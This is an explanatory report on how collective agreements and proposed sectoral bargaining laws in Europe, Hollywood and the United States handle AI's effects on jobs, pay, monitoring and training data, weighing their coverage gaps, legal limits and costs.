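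## What have industry-wide agreements done about AI so far?

An industry-wide agreement can hold competing firms to the same rules on AI, so no firm loses customers by following them. Few agreements have used this advantage yet. Hollywood's contracts set common prices for some uses of AI, but most European agreements that mention AI set out principles, such as human control over decisions about staff, and let each firm decide what to automate.

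### Adding a competitor

The firm in the earlier example paid 100 workers $60,000 each, or $6 million a year, and could buy an AI system to do their work for $5 million. Suppose it has a rival with the same size, costs and choice. The first firm's union contract requires it to keep the 100 workers, but the rival has no union. The table also shows a newcomer that starts later and stays outside any agreement.

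| Who must keep the workers | First firm's cost | Rival's cost | Newcomer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| The first firm only | $6 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Both firms | $6 million | $6 million | $5 million |

If only the first firm has to keep its workers, the rival can automate, charge its customers up to $1 million a year less and still earn what it did before. The first firm then loses business, and its workers may lose their jobs despite the contract. The workers could close the gap by each taking a $10,000 pay cut, which would leave them with $50,000, still more than the $40,000 they could earn elsewhere. But if the price of the AI system fell to $3 million, they would have to accept $30,000 to match its cost, and they would earn more by leaving.

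If one agreement covers both firms, neither can undercut the other, and the workers keep their full pay, but customers miss the lower prices that automation might have brought. If the system costs $5 million, customers give up at most $1 million for each firm, while the workers avoid losing $2 million. If it costs $3 million, customers may give up $3 million to save the workers the same $2 million, which is a bad exchange.

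A wasteful rule may also last longer when it covers every firm in the industry. If only one firm has to keep 100 workers it doesn't need, it will offer its union money to lift the rule. If the rule covers two firms that would both automate without it, they have less reason to pay, because competition could force them to pass the whole saving on to customers. The $2 million yearly charge for using AI in the earlier example avoids this problem, because both firms could buy the system once it became cheap enough, without renegotiating the agreement.

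The newcomer can undercut both firms by starting with the AI system. Some governments could extend the agreement to it, but that helps only if the rule can constrain a firm that has never had workers. A ban on AI layoffs wouldn't, because the newcomer has nobody to lay off, whereas a charge on each insurance claim that AI decides would cost it as much as any other firm.

Extension also applies only within a country's borders. An insurer can have its claims handled in another country, and customers can buy some services directly from abroad, whereas a hospital has to treat most of its patients where they live. Employers may also hire a contractor covered by another industry's agreement, or by none. Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025), in *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, compared negotiations over AI on several continents and concluded that they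 worked better where employers were less able to avoid agreements in these ways. Strong worker representation and solidarity between groups of workers also seemed to help. These are case studies, so they can't show how much each condition contributed.

### Hollywood's joint bargaining

Hollywood has the closest thing to industry-wide bargaining in the United States. The major studios negotiate together, so a studio that pays a writer the full fee for reworking an AI draft knows that the others must do the same.

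The agreements also cover freelancers as they move from job to job. An actor who works for four studios in a year has the same rules on consent and pay for digital replicas at each one. A ban on layoffs would do little for people whose jobs end when filming does. This may be one reason the unions tied their AI terms to the work itself, through a fee for each script and pay for the days an actor would have worked. Such terms work even for a producer's first film, so they can cover new producers that sign the agreements.

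Terms won by one union also tend to spread to others. The writers and actors, for example, have matching 2026 clauses on AI training. This helps a union that might not have won the term by itself, but it can also limit what a union can win. If the studios have promised one union only notice of training licences, they will be reluctant to give another a right of consent, because the first would ask for the same next time.

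No government extends these agreements to producers that haven't signed them. Producers sign mainly because they need the unions' members. SAG-AFTRA forbids its members to work for producers that haven't signed, so anyone who wants to hire a well-known actor generally has to accept the union's terms.

AI weakens this hold. A company that generates both its scripts and its performers needs no union members, so it has little reason to sign a union agreement, and the rules on synthetic performers would not apply to it. Its films could compete with films whose producers pay human actors. How much this matters depends on whether audiences want to watch generated films.

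#### The German film agreement

Germany's film industry reached an agreement on generative AI in February 2025 without strikes like Hollywood's, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *From Hollywood to Germany* (2025). The unions ver.di and BFFS signed it with the producers' association. WageIndicator's *Germany* (2025) reports that producers must get an actor's consent to use a digital replica and pay appropriately for it, and that the agreement provides for an evaluation every six months. UNI Global Union's *First collective agreement on the use of AI in film and TV* (2025) notes that the agreement does not cover older AI techniques for copying or altering performances.

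The agreement deals mainly with replicas, but the unions had wanted more. In January 2024, ver.di (2024) told its members that the two unions had asked producers to forgo uses of generative AI that would reduce shooting days, and that the producers were resisting. Requiring consent protects an actor whom a producer wants to copy, but it doesn't help a make-up artist who loses work because there are fewer shooting days.

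The agreement also has gaps in coverage. According to the producers' announcement, Produktionsallianz's *Der KI-Tarifvertrag für die Film- und Fernsehbranche* (2025), it runs from March 2025 to June 2026 and applies only to companies and actors already covered by the industry's collective agreement. Netflix made a separate deal with the actors' union. The text published by BFFS (2025) applies only between those two parties, and one of its stated aims is to help Netflix expand production and work more efficiently.

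In March 2024, the actors' union BFFS (2024) asked the German government to give public film funding only to productions that meet minimum social standards. This condition could bind companies that never signed an agreement, if they wanted the funding.

### Norway's data agreements

Scandinavian unions were bargaining over computers 50 years ago. In the early 1970s Norway's metalworkers' union worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard to understand the systems that employers were installing. In 1975 the country's main union and employer confederations signed a national agreement on computer systems. It required employers to tell union representatives about planned systems in language non-specialists could follow, and it allowed workers to elect a representative to deal with computer questions. Agreements of this kind became known as data agreements.

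The agreements gave workers no veto and bound only the employers represented in signing them. A 1977 law then gave workers across the economy similar rights to information and to help design the systems they used. A sector or national agreement can thus test rules that legislation may later adopt.

The Scandinavian projects also led to participatory design, a method in which a system's future users help design it. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1975 account by Nygaard and Olav Terje Bergo for the claim that workers resisted change less because they had influence over it. But Nygaard and Bergo had worked on the union project themselves, so their account is not an independent test of the claim.

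Elmqvist and colleagues also point to a limit that Norwegian metalworkers didn't face. Training a large AI model can cost more than a billion dollars, so no workplace can realistically take part in it. Workers can still influence how their employer adapts the model and what it uses the model for.

### European framework texts

In June 2020 the main European union and employer organisations signed a framework agreement on digitalisation. *It takes two to code* (Molina, Butollo and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a repeated process in which the two sides map how technology is changing work, adopt a strategy and then develop measures for their own circumstances. The agreement also supports the principle of human control over AI. The signatories left their national members to put it into practice, so it places no direct duty on firms.

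The banking industry's declaration of May 2024 is more detailed. The European Social Partners in the banking sector's *Joint Declaration on Employment Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) includes these principles:

- AI alone should not decide whom to hire, promote or discipline, and employees can challenge such decisions.
- Employers should provide the training that staff need to adapt to new technology, during working hours.
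- AI surveillance should be limited, transparent and proportionate.
- Employers should not sell workers' data on the strength of an individual worker's consent.

The declaration also describes the organisation of work as "the responsibility of the employer". It encourages retraining and help with changing jobs, but it doesn't limit job cuts or require severance pay.

The declaration does not bind banks, and its signatories only "strongly encourage" national unions and employers to use it. Malvolti, a vice-president of the union federation that signed it, says in the presentation *Anthropocentric approach to AI* that no transnational negotiation produces a legally binding agreement. The signatories planned a full evaluation towards the end of their 2025–2026 work programme.

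The declaration has influenced other texts, but it is much harder to tell whether any bank has used AI differently as a result. Bank of Ireland and its union published an AI agreement in March 2025 with some wording that closely matches the declaration's, as RTÉ's *FSU and Bank of Ireland launch AI agreement* shows. Belgian negotiators in banking and insurance also referred to the European declarations in 2024, according to Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025).

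### National and sector agreements

#### Spain

Sector agreements in Spain normally bind every firm in the industry, including those outside the employers' association that signed. One agreement in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2026), the government's official gazette, is by its own terms the compulsory minimum for firms without their own agreement. It also applies to firms that have one, on matters that the law doesn't reserve for company agreements. Spanish unions and employers could therefore bind a domestic firm as soon as it enters the industry.

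Spain's banking agreement, CCOO Servicios' *XXV Convenio Colectivo de Banca 2024-2026* (2025), gives employees the right not to be subject to decisions based only on automated variables, except where the law allows such decisions. An employee who disputes a decision based only on an algorithm can ask for a person to intervene, but the bank chooses the person. The bank must also tell worker representatives what data such systems use, how they work and how the bank evaluates the results.

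This duty to inform applies only when AI makes a decision about staff with no human involved, so a bank could avoid it by having a manager approve each decision. The duty also would not apply to an AI system that replaced the bank's loan officers, because that system would make decisions about customers, not staff. A separate duty in Spanish law is harder to avoid. Olmedo Jiménez (2025) explains in *Artificial intelligence in Spanish collective bargaining agreements* that it covers algorithms that affect decisions about working conditions or jobs.

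Some other Spanish agreements go further. The chemical industry's agreement requires employers to give notice of new technology and their reasons for it, early enough for worker representatives to study the consequences and write a report (Tascón López, *La inteligencia artificial en la negociación colectiva*, 2026). *Estudio de la negociación colectiva en IA y digitalización* (Díez Prat and Goux Corredera) reprints a stronger clause, which covers information and documentation workers in the Basque province of Gipuzkoa. If an algorithm contributes to decisions about these workers, their employer must pay for an outside audit and agree on the auditor with the works council. Food retailers in A Coruña must inform and consult representatives about technology-related dismissals.

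Clauses on AI are rare. Díez Prat and Goux Corredera searched 4,917 Spanish agreements published from 2022 to 2024 and found only 20 that mentioned AI or algorithms, including four of the 244 national sector agreements. Most of the 20 only repeated existing law. The count gives a national banking agreement the same weight as a contract at one small company, and it leaves out agreements from before 2022, so it doesn't measure how many workers have such a clause. In July 2026, Tascón López reported that most agreements still had no specific rules on AI, but that this was changing quickly.

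AI clauses spread once an important industry adopts them. The banking industry first agreed on AI terms in March 2021, and consumer lenders and similar companies adopted comparable ones that October, according to Molina and colleagues. Spain's main unions and employers' organisations also included AI in their 2023 cross-industry agreement. The union official Valera Ferrio calls this agreement binding on the parties, but it works mainly as guidance for negotiators of sector and company agreements.

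#### Belgium, Italy and Ireland

Belgium has an older rule that covers AI without mentioning it. Under Collective Agreement No. 39, signed in 1983, an employer that invests in new technology with significant collective consequences must explain in writing what the technology is, the reasons for introducing it and how it will affect workers. The employer must then consult workers' representatives about jobs, working conditions and retraining. The agreement applies across the private sector to employers with at least 50 workers.

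An employer that skips these steps and dismisses someone because of the technology owes that person three months' pay. If the dismissal comes around the time of the change, the employer has to prove that it had another reason, whereas at Eastern Illinois University the union has to prove that the technology was the cause. Three months' pay is too little to deter an employer that expects to save the worker's salary for years.

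In Italy, negotiators amended a national agreement in April 2024 to cover companies that deal with AI. Eurofound reports that the amended agreement recognises new posts, such as AI ethics specialists, who should help reduce the risk that AI replaces workers. It also emphasises retraining. Italian agreements formally bind only members of the organisations that signed them, although courts often use the agreed pay rates as a benchmark for other employers.

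Ireland's public service agreement for 2024–2026 puts the main obligation on the workers' side. The unions agreed to cooperate with technological change, including "maximising the benefits" of AI. A sector agreement can therefore speed up adoption as well as restrain it. The unions' cooperation may have made the government more willing to raise pay.

#### Germany and Denmark

In 2021, unions and employers in the metal and electrical industry of North Rhine-Westphalia agreed on a procedure for negotiating the future of individual plants. It lets a works council open talks about production targets, staffing and skills before there is a crisis. Molina and colleagues note that the procedure could be useful for AI, though it wasn't written for it. For instance, if an employer plans to automate a plant's quality checks, the works council could ask how many people the plant will need in three years.

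Danish cooperation agreements require management to involve employees when it introduces new technology, but only at workplaces with a collective agreement. Denmark also has no general system for extending collective agreements to employers that haven't signed them. The 2021 agreement for food delivery set rules on tracking couriers and was meant to cover the whole sector. When Molina and colleagues wrote, only Just Eat had joined, and the rules covered only some of its couriers. Much like the first firm in the example, Just Eat had rivals that were free to employ couriers on cheaper terms.

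A more demanding Danish agreement covers a single cleaning platform, Hilfr. Under its 2024 terms, Hilfr is fully responsible for its algorithms' decisions and must explain them, and workers can contest them through Denmark's labour dispute system.

| Agreement | What it obliges a firm to do | Does it bind employers who didn't sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian data agreement, 1975 | Inform workers about computer systems and involve them | No, though a later law gave similar rights |
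| European framework on digitalisation, 2020 | Nothing directly | No |
| European banking declaration, 2024 | Nothing directly | No |
| Spanish banking agreement | Limit fully automated decisions about staff and explain them | Yes, within the industry |
| Belgian Agreement No. 39 | Explain new technology and consult on it | Yes, with at least 50 workers |
| Amended Italian agreement, 2024 | Mainly inform and train staff | Formally no |
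| Danish food delivery agreement, 2021 | Follow rules on tracking couriers | No |
| German film agreement, 2025 | Get consent for replicas and pay for them | No |

No study appears to have measured how any of these agreements changed the number of jobs or the speed at which firms adopted technology.

### Is it a weakness to leave deployment to the firm?

In a survey of European service unions in 32 countries, FES's *Collective Bargaining Practices on Artificial Intelligence* found that 69 percent had no AI agreement and another 11 percent didn't know of any. Most of the agreements it analysed referred to technology only in general terms.

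There is a good case for keeping sector agreements general, because detailed rules on scheduling software that suit a bank with 30,000 staff may not suit one with 40. Molina and colleagues distinguish protective standards, which give large groups of workers the same minimum, from participatory ones, which give representatives in each company the right to negotiate for themselves. A German works council that can withhold consent to monitoring can do more about a particular system than a national committee unfamiliar with it.

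But this division of labour works only if someone in the firm can take over the negotiating. Most jobs in Spain are in small firms, where unions struggle to represent workers. Even in Germany, about half of the works councils that Krzywdzinski and Wotschack surveyed had no real part in planning, introducing or overseeing AI. A sector agreement that leaves AI to local talks could at least give local representatives early notice, a paid expert and an arbitrator if the talks fail.

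The example of the two firms suggests that industry-wide agreements are most useful for expensive rules, because a single firm will resist a rule that raises its costs above its rivals'. Rules about how to set up a particular system can vary between firms without giving any of them a large advantage, so they can be left to each firm.

Many European texts instead set common principles for decisions about staff, which cost employers fairly little, and leave job losses and the sharing of gains to each firm. If both firms in the example followed the banking declaration, each could still replace its 100 workers for $5 million, and a firm that kept them would still have costs $1 million above its rival's.

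French negotiators do cover jobs in company agreements on AI. According to Eurofound, 34.7 percent of French company agreements from 2017 to 2024 that address AI mention employment, compared with 3.9 percent of all company agreements. But a company that promises to protect jobs in such an agreement bears the cost alone.

Employers' resistance probably explains part of the pattern. An employers' association can sign a statement of principles without asking its members to pay for anything. The German producers did not want to give up savings on shooting days. In Luxembourg, unions have proposed a cross-industry agreement on AI, but the union confederation OGBL believes employers would rather bargain company by company.

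Negotiators also have a reasonable excuse to be cautious, because a badly chosen price or ban would do more damage across an industry than at one firm. That risk is a weaker argument against minimum severance or paid retraining for anyone who loses a job to technology, since neither requires predicting what AI will be able to do. Prices for using AI are easiest to set where unions and employers already agree on a unit to count, such as a script or a day's filming. In banking, they would first have to agree on a unit, such as a loan application.

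## Could countries without sectoral bargaining build it for AI?

In the United States, Britain and New Zealand, most private-sector unions bargain with one employer at a time, so an industry-wide agreement on AI would usually need a new law. American think tanks and a Harvard centre published several plans in 2026. Governments that have tried something similar have often needed years to set even a pay floor. New Zealand repealed its system before any agreement was reached, and none of the recent schemes appears to have set a rule on AI.

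### The plans of 2026

The plans rely on sectoral bargaining and standards boards. The government appoints people to a standards board to represent workers, employers and the public. The board recommends minimum terms for an industry, or occasionally sets them. The Economic Policy Institute's *Sectoral bargaining FAQ* notes that union members usually have no direct say in who represents them on a board or in whether to accept its standards.

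Patrick Oakford's November 2026 paper for the Roosevelt Institute, *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, considers both. It asks Congress to stop federal labour law from overriding state laws on multi-employer bargaining over AI and related technologies. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published on November 30, focuses more on existing forms of bargaining. It supports the PRO Act, a long-stalled bill that would make it easier to form a union and get a first contract. The bill would help workers bargain over AI at their own firm, but the resulting agreements wouldn't bind the firm's competitors.

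The *State Sectoral Bargaining Act* (2026), a model state law from Harvard's Center for Labor and Just Economy, sets out in legal detail how sectoral bargaining could work. It comes in two versions, and the one described here gives the state more power. This version would create a seven-member board made up of the state's labour commissioner and six people chosen by the governor. Three of the six would come from the general public, two from the workers' side and one from the employers' side. Employers could reasonably complain about having fewer seats than workers.

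A union or other worker organisation would start the process by proposing a sector, such as insurance claims handling.

| Stage | What the model law requires |
|---|---|
| Access to workers and their contact details | Support from 200 workers or 5 percent of the sector, whichever is less |
| The right to bargain for the sector | Support from 1,000 workers or 25 percent, whichever is less |
| Negotiation | Six months, then three months of mediation or arbitration |
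| Approval | A majority of the votes that workers in the sector cast |
| Length of the agreement | Three to five years |

Employers could form associations to negotiate for them, with votes in proportion to the number of workers each employs. If none came forward, the board could appoint one. If talks failed, either side could ask the board to write the terms, but only after workers had voted to let it. The board could skip that vote if it found deliberate, serious and sustained bad faith.

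The two sides would have to reach some agreement on three uses of AI:

- replacing workers, reducing their numbers or materially changing their jobs
- monitoring them
- deciding whom to hire, discipline or dismiss.

In the sectors it covered, this list would end the American dispute over whether employers must bargain about replacing people with AI. But the parties wouldn't need to resolve every issue under each heading, so a short notice period might be enough. The board would provide independent technologists free of charge to check either side's claims about a system.

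#### A way to buy out of the rules

The agreement would bind every employer in the sector, including those that took no part in the talks. According to the Center for Labor and Just Economy's *Model Sectoral Law User Guide & FAQs* (2026), arbitrators, the board and the courts could all enforce it, with penalties counted per worker and per day.

However, an employer would only have to match the agreement's overall value, so a more generous term could make up for a less generous one. This is sensible for pay and pensions, but it could weaken a rule on AI.

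Suppose the agreement says that a person must review every claim an AI system rejects. An insurer with 400 claims handlers might instead offer each of them $1,500 a year, which would cost $600,000, and argue that its package is worth as much to them as the agreement. An insurer that had already cut its staff to 40 could make the same offer for $60,000. Firms that had automated more would therefore pay less to escape the rule. A state could prevent this by excluding the AI terms from the comparison between the package and the agreement.

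The guide also says that a state could adopt the law only for bargaining over AI. A narrower law might pass more easily, but workers could not use it to bargain for keeping their jobs by accepting lower pay.

### What similar schemes have achieved

California's first fast-food bill would have given a 13-member council power over wages, hours, safety and training, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Fast Food Bill Inches US Toward Bargaining by Sector* (2022). It became law that September. Restaurant companies then gathered enough signatures to force a referendum, which suspended the law. In 2023 the two sides settled on a weaker, nine-member council.

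The legislature set a $20 minimum wage itself, and the council can raise it by at most 3.5 percent a year. When the Economic Policy Institute reviewed the council in 2026, the council had not raised the wage and had not met since its chair resigned in June 2025. The governor had not yet named a successor.

Minnesota's nursing home board has done better. Lawmakers created it in 2023 with three state commissioners, three worker representatives and three employer representatives. It issued its first rules the next year, including extra holiday pay and a minimum wage of $19 an hour in 2026 and $20.50 in 2027, though the wage still needed federal approval. The Economic Policy Institute attributes the board's progress to its dedicated staff and a clear procedure for turning decisions into rules. The board's binding powers mostly concern pay, so it would probably need a new law before it could regulate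 AI.

New Zealand's Fair Pay Agreements Act took effect in December 2022. A union could start talks for an industry or occupation with support from 1,000 workers or 10 percent of those affected. If talks failed, a public authority could set the terms. Harvard's model law has a similar threshold and last resort. Unions for bus drivers, supermarket workers, hospitality staff and others began the process in 2023, but a new government repealed the Act that December. The Act's list of bargaining topics included redundancy but had no separate heading for technology.

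In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for a body in which unions and employers will negotiate pay and conditions for adult social care in England. In 2025 the government planned for the first agreement to take effect in 2028, with £500 million to help pay for it. Ministers must approve an agreement and put it into regulations before it binds employers. The body could conceivably discuss software that schedules or tracks carers, but its purpose is to raise pay in an industry that struggles to recruit.

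| Scheme | Time from law to first result | Result | Rules on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| California fast food | None from the council by mid-2026 | The legislature set the $20 wage | None |
| Minnesota nursing homes | About a year to first rules | Holiday pay, training on rights and a wage floor | None |
| New Zealand | None in about a year | Repealed before any agreement | None |
| English social care | Planned for 2028, over two years after the Act | No agreement yet | None planned |
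| Massachusetts rideshare | 18 months to certify a union | Companies must now bargain | Possible |

The rideshare laws come closest to covering AI. Massachusetts voters approved sectoral bargaining for about 70,000 drivers in November 2024, and a union won certification in May 2026. California has passed a similar law for some 800,000 drivers that lets their union bargain over deactivations, in which a company cuts a driver off from its app, often with the help of software. Talks in Massachusetts must run for at least seven months before either side can get binding arbitration.

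American standards boards can be slower still. New York created a farm board in 2019 to consider overtime. The state adopted the board's recommendation in 2023, and the change will take full effect in 2032. Governments can also accept only part of a board's advice. In Colorado, a board recommended $25 an hour for care workers by 2026, and the legislature chose $17. The Economic Policy Institute lists results for a dozen recent boards, and none of those results concerns technology.

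This record suggests that a scheme starting from nothing in 2027 might not produce its first AI rule before 2029, and that a hostile government could stop it before then. It doesn't show that sectoral bargaining over AI would fail, because most of these schemes cover low-paid work where pay was the obvious priority, and New Zealand's had too little time for a fair test.

### Why American states can't simply pass the model law

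OnLabor explains that courts have long read the National Labor Relations Act as overriding state law, although the Act doesn't say that it does. States can't regulate conduct that the Act arguably protects or prohibits, or interfere where Congress meant unions and employers to settle matters by their own economic strength. A state therefore can't order private insurers to negotiate jointly with the union that represents their claims handlers. Under federal law the union may propose joint talks, but it can't insist on them.

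Some employers agree to bargain jointly even without a sectoral system. In May 2026, a union and New York's hotel association reached an eight-year agreement covering 250 hotels and nearly 30,000 workers. Joint bargaining of this kind works where a union is already strong in most of the industry, which is rare in office work.

States have more freedom to set bargaining rules for workers whom the federal Act excludes, including their own employees, farm and domestic workers, and independent contractors. Many government clerks and freelance translators do work that AI can do, so a state could start with them. But most office workers exposed to AI have private employers and would have to wait for Congress to act.

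New York and California passed laws in 2025 to take over some private-sector cases when the federal labour board was not functioning properly. Federal courts blocked both within months. Washington State passed a narrower law in March 2026, which takes effect only if federal law stops overriding state rules or the federal board loses or gives up jurisdiction.

Standards boards have a better chance, because states may set minimum terms for everyone. In 1987 the Supreme Court upheld a Maine law that required severance pay when a large plant closed. On the same basis, a board could probably require severance for people who lose their jobs to AI. The Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2025) argues that federal law allows such boards if states design them correctly, though many existing boards do little to increase workers' power.

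Alex MacDonald, a lawyer at Littler, a firm that represents employers, is more sceptical. *Politics, Preemption, Minimum Labor Standards* (MacDonald, 2026) treats the federal Act as a single system that state measures, including industry councils, can erode. His concern is reasonable where a board's main effect is to get employers and a union to negotiate. An ordinary minimum severance requirement seems less likely to do this.

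#### Freelancers and price-fixing

Antitrust law creates a separate problem for freelancers. Employees may join together to demand higher pay, but courts can treat independent contractors who do so as businesses fixing prices. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against a group of private lawyers who had refused to take court-appointed cases until Washington, D.C. raised their fees. Illustrators who jointly refused to let clients train AI on their drawings for less than a set fee could face a similar claim.

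Some independent contractors may still be able to bargain collectively. In 2022 a US federal appeals court held that jockeys in Puerto Rico could jointly refuse to race in a dispute over pay, even if they were independent contractors, because they were selling only their labour. An illustrator who licenses finished pictures sells more than labour, so the ruling may not help. The same year, the European Commission issued guidelines that allow many self-employed people who work alone to bargain collectively.

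An American state can also protect a scheme from antitrust law by clearly choosing to replace competition and then supervising the results. In 2015, Seattle passed an ordinance letting Uber and Lyft drivers bargain, and the US Chamber of Commerce sued. A federal appeals court held that labour law didn't override the ordinance but that antitrust law could still apply, partly because the state itself wasn't supervising the deals.

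The model law tries to avoid that mistake by having a state board approve every agreement. It also forbids bargaining over prices and output in the product market, which could leave some AI rules open to challenge. For example, a cap on how many claims an AI system may decide each day protects jobs, but an insurer could argue that it limits output.

### Bargaining over training data

Workers can also try to bargain with the companies that make AI, instead of the employers that use it. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that journalists, researchers, artists and others whose work trains AI form organisations to negotiate how that work is used. These organisations could ask for payment, reports on how a company uses the work, and limits on what the resulting system may do.

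Vincent and colleagues argue that a news report may take weeks to produce but costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Copyright and the difficulty of extracting useful information from large amounts of text have kept the price up, but AI removes much of that difficulty. They expect that if producers can't earn a return, there will be less new information and more power for the few companies able to exploit it.

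One translator has almost no leverage here, because a model trained without her work would be about as good, but a group that controlled most translations from Finnish might have a lot. Its members would also have to stop AI companies from getting the same material from other sources, such as pirated copies. Vincent and colleagues therefore want governments to create antitrust safe harbours for these groups, and researchers to improve methods for estimating how much particular data contributes to a model.

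Ownership limits who could use this approach. Employers usually own what their staff write, so a newspaper can license its archive without asking its reporters. Hollywood writers have the same difficulty, and in 2026 they won only the right to be notified of some licences. Freelancers more often keep the rights to their work, but they are also the most exposed to antitrust claims.

A payment for training doesn't protect anyone's job, either. The translators might be paid well for their data and still lose most of their work to the system trained on it. To prevent that, they would have to win limits on the system's use, and an AI company would presumably pay much less for the data if it couldn't sell the system to translation agencies. Vincent and colleagues reply that companies would get better and more reliable data from people with a stake in the result. That may be true of new material,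 but it gives a company little reason to pay for work it has already used.

### The case against industry-wide rules

#### One rule for different firms

Economists have found substantial economic costs from setting the same pay for very different firms. Tito Boeri and colleagues compared Italy, where national agreements leave little room for local differences in pay, with Germany, where firms have more freedom to set it. They estimated in 2021 that German-style flexibility would raise Italian employment by about 11 percent, mainly because pay could then reflect local productivity.

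AI rules could do similar damage if they required the same staffing at every workplace. Advocates answer that sector-wide rules should set only minimum standards and leave the details to be negotiated at each workplace, but most American workplaces have no union to do that.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce points to the decline of sectoral bargaining in Germany as a warning. The decline suggests that many employers leave such systems when they can. But a firm might leave because an agreement is inefficient or because it wants to pay less than its competitors, and the falling coverage rate is consistent with either reason.

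#### Workers without a voice in the vote

In a guest post on sectoral bargaining for a labour-relations consultancy, MacDonald also attacks the model law for abandoning what he sees as the usual pretence that workers have a choice. In a sector of 100,000 people, a union with support from 1 percent could start bargaining for everyone. Workers must still approve the agreement, but the law sets no minimum turnout. If a fifth of workers voted, just over a tenth of the workforce could bind the whole sector. A minimum turnout would fix this, but it would also let employers defeat an agreement by discouraging people from voting.

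Future workers and customers would have no vote. The state board would check whether pay and benefits were high enough, but it would have no explicit duty to consider whether the terms were too costly for anyone else. Established firms might welcome expensive rules that kept out smaller rivals. The economist Jeremy Magruder estimated in 2012 that extending agreements across South African industries cut employment by 8 to 13 percent, with most of the loss in small firms.

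Those agreements mainly concerned pay, so the figure doesn't apply directly to AI, but it is still a good reason to prefer terms that cost a new firm little until it displaces a worker. The board's public members could also review each agreement's effect on prices and market entry, if the law required it.

#### Delay

If AI could save an industry $1.2 billion a year, every month of delay would cost $100 million. In medicine, delay could lead to deaths. If software that detects sepsis early would prevent 20 deaths a month in one state, making hospitals wait nine months for talks to finish would result in 180 preventable deaths.

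The model law's bargaining rules don't require employers to wait during talks, and an agreement doesn't have to either. An agreement could let hospitals use the software immediately but forbid them to cut nursing staff because of it until the two sides had agreed on terms. Patients would benefit right away, and only the wage savings would be delayed. Negotiators would still have to decide which tools qualified, since a vendor could describe almost any hospital software as a safety measure. Some tools also make care worse, and a short review by nurses might catch them.

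#### Doubts within the labour movement

Some people who want stronger unions also distrust these schemes. The Nation's *How Workers Can Achieve Real Power* asks what would happen under an anti-worker administration, and how to stop a national minimum from becoming the most that anyone gets. It argues for building industry bargaining by strengthening unions at individual workplaces instead. New Zealand's repeal and California's unfilled chair position suggest that the political risk is real.

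Workers who get the terms without joining may also see little reason to pay dues, and the union may then be too weak to enforce those terms. Illinois legislators tried to solve this for rideshare drivers with a charge of 20 cents a ride, of which 16 cents would go to the drivers' union for education and enforcement. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature when the Economic Policy Institute described it.

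#### Firms with no workers

The rideshare laws apply to companies that engage drivers. A robotaxi company has no drivers, so an agreement that raised costs for Uber and Lyft would presumably not apply to it. Better terms for drivers could then speed up their replacement with robotaxis.

The model law has the same gap, because it covers only employers that have workers in the sector. A state could narrow the gap if it defined sectors by industry instead of occupation. If the sector were the whole insurance industry, it would include a new company with 12 engineers and no claims handlers. An agreement could then charge the company for each claim its AI decided, provided the ban on bargaining over output and prices allowed such a charge.

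Where it didn't, the legislature could impose the charge as a tax, which would apply even to a firm with no employees. A standards board could recommend the rate, but lawmakers would have the final say and could spend the money on something other than displaced workers. Roosevelt Forward's *To Confront AI Monopolies, We Need Worker Power* also argues for pairing sectoral bargaining with regulation of companies.
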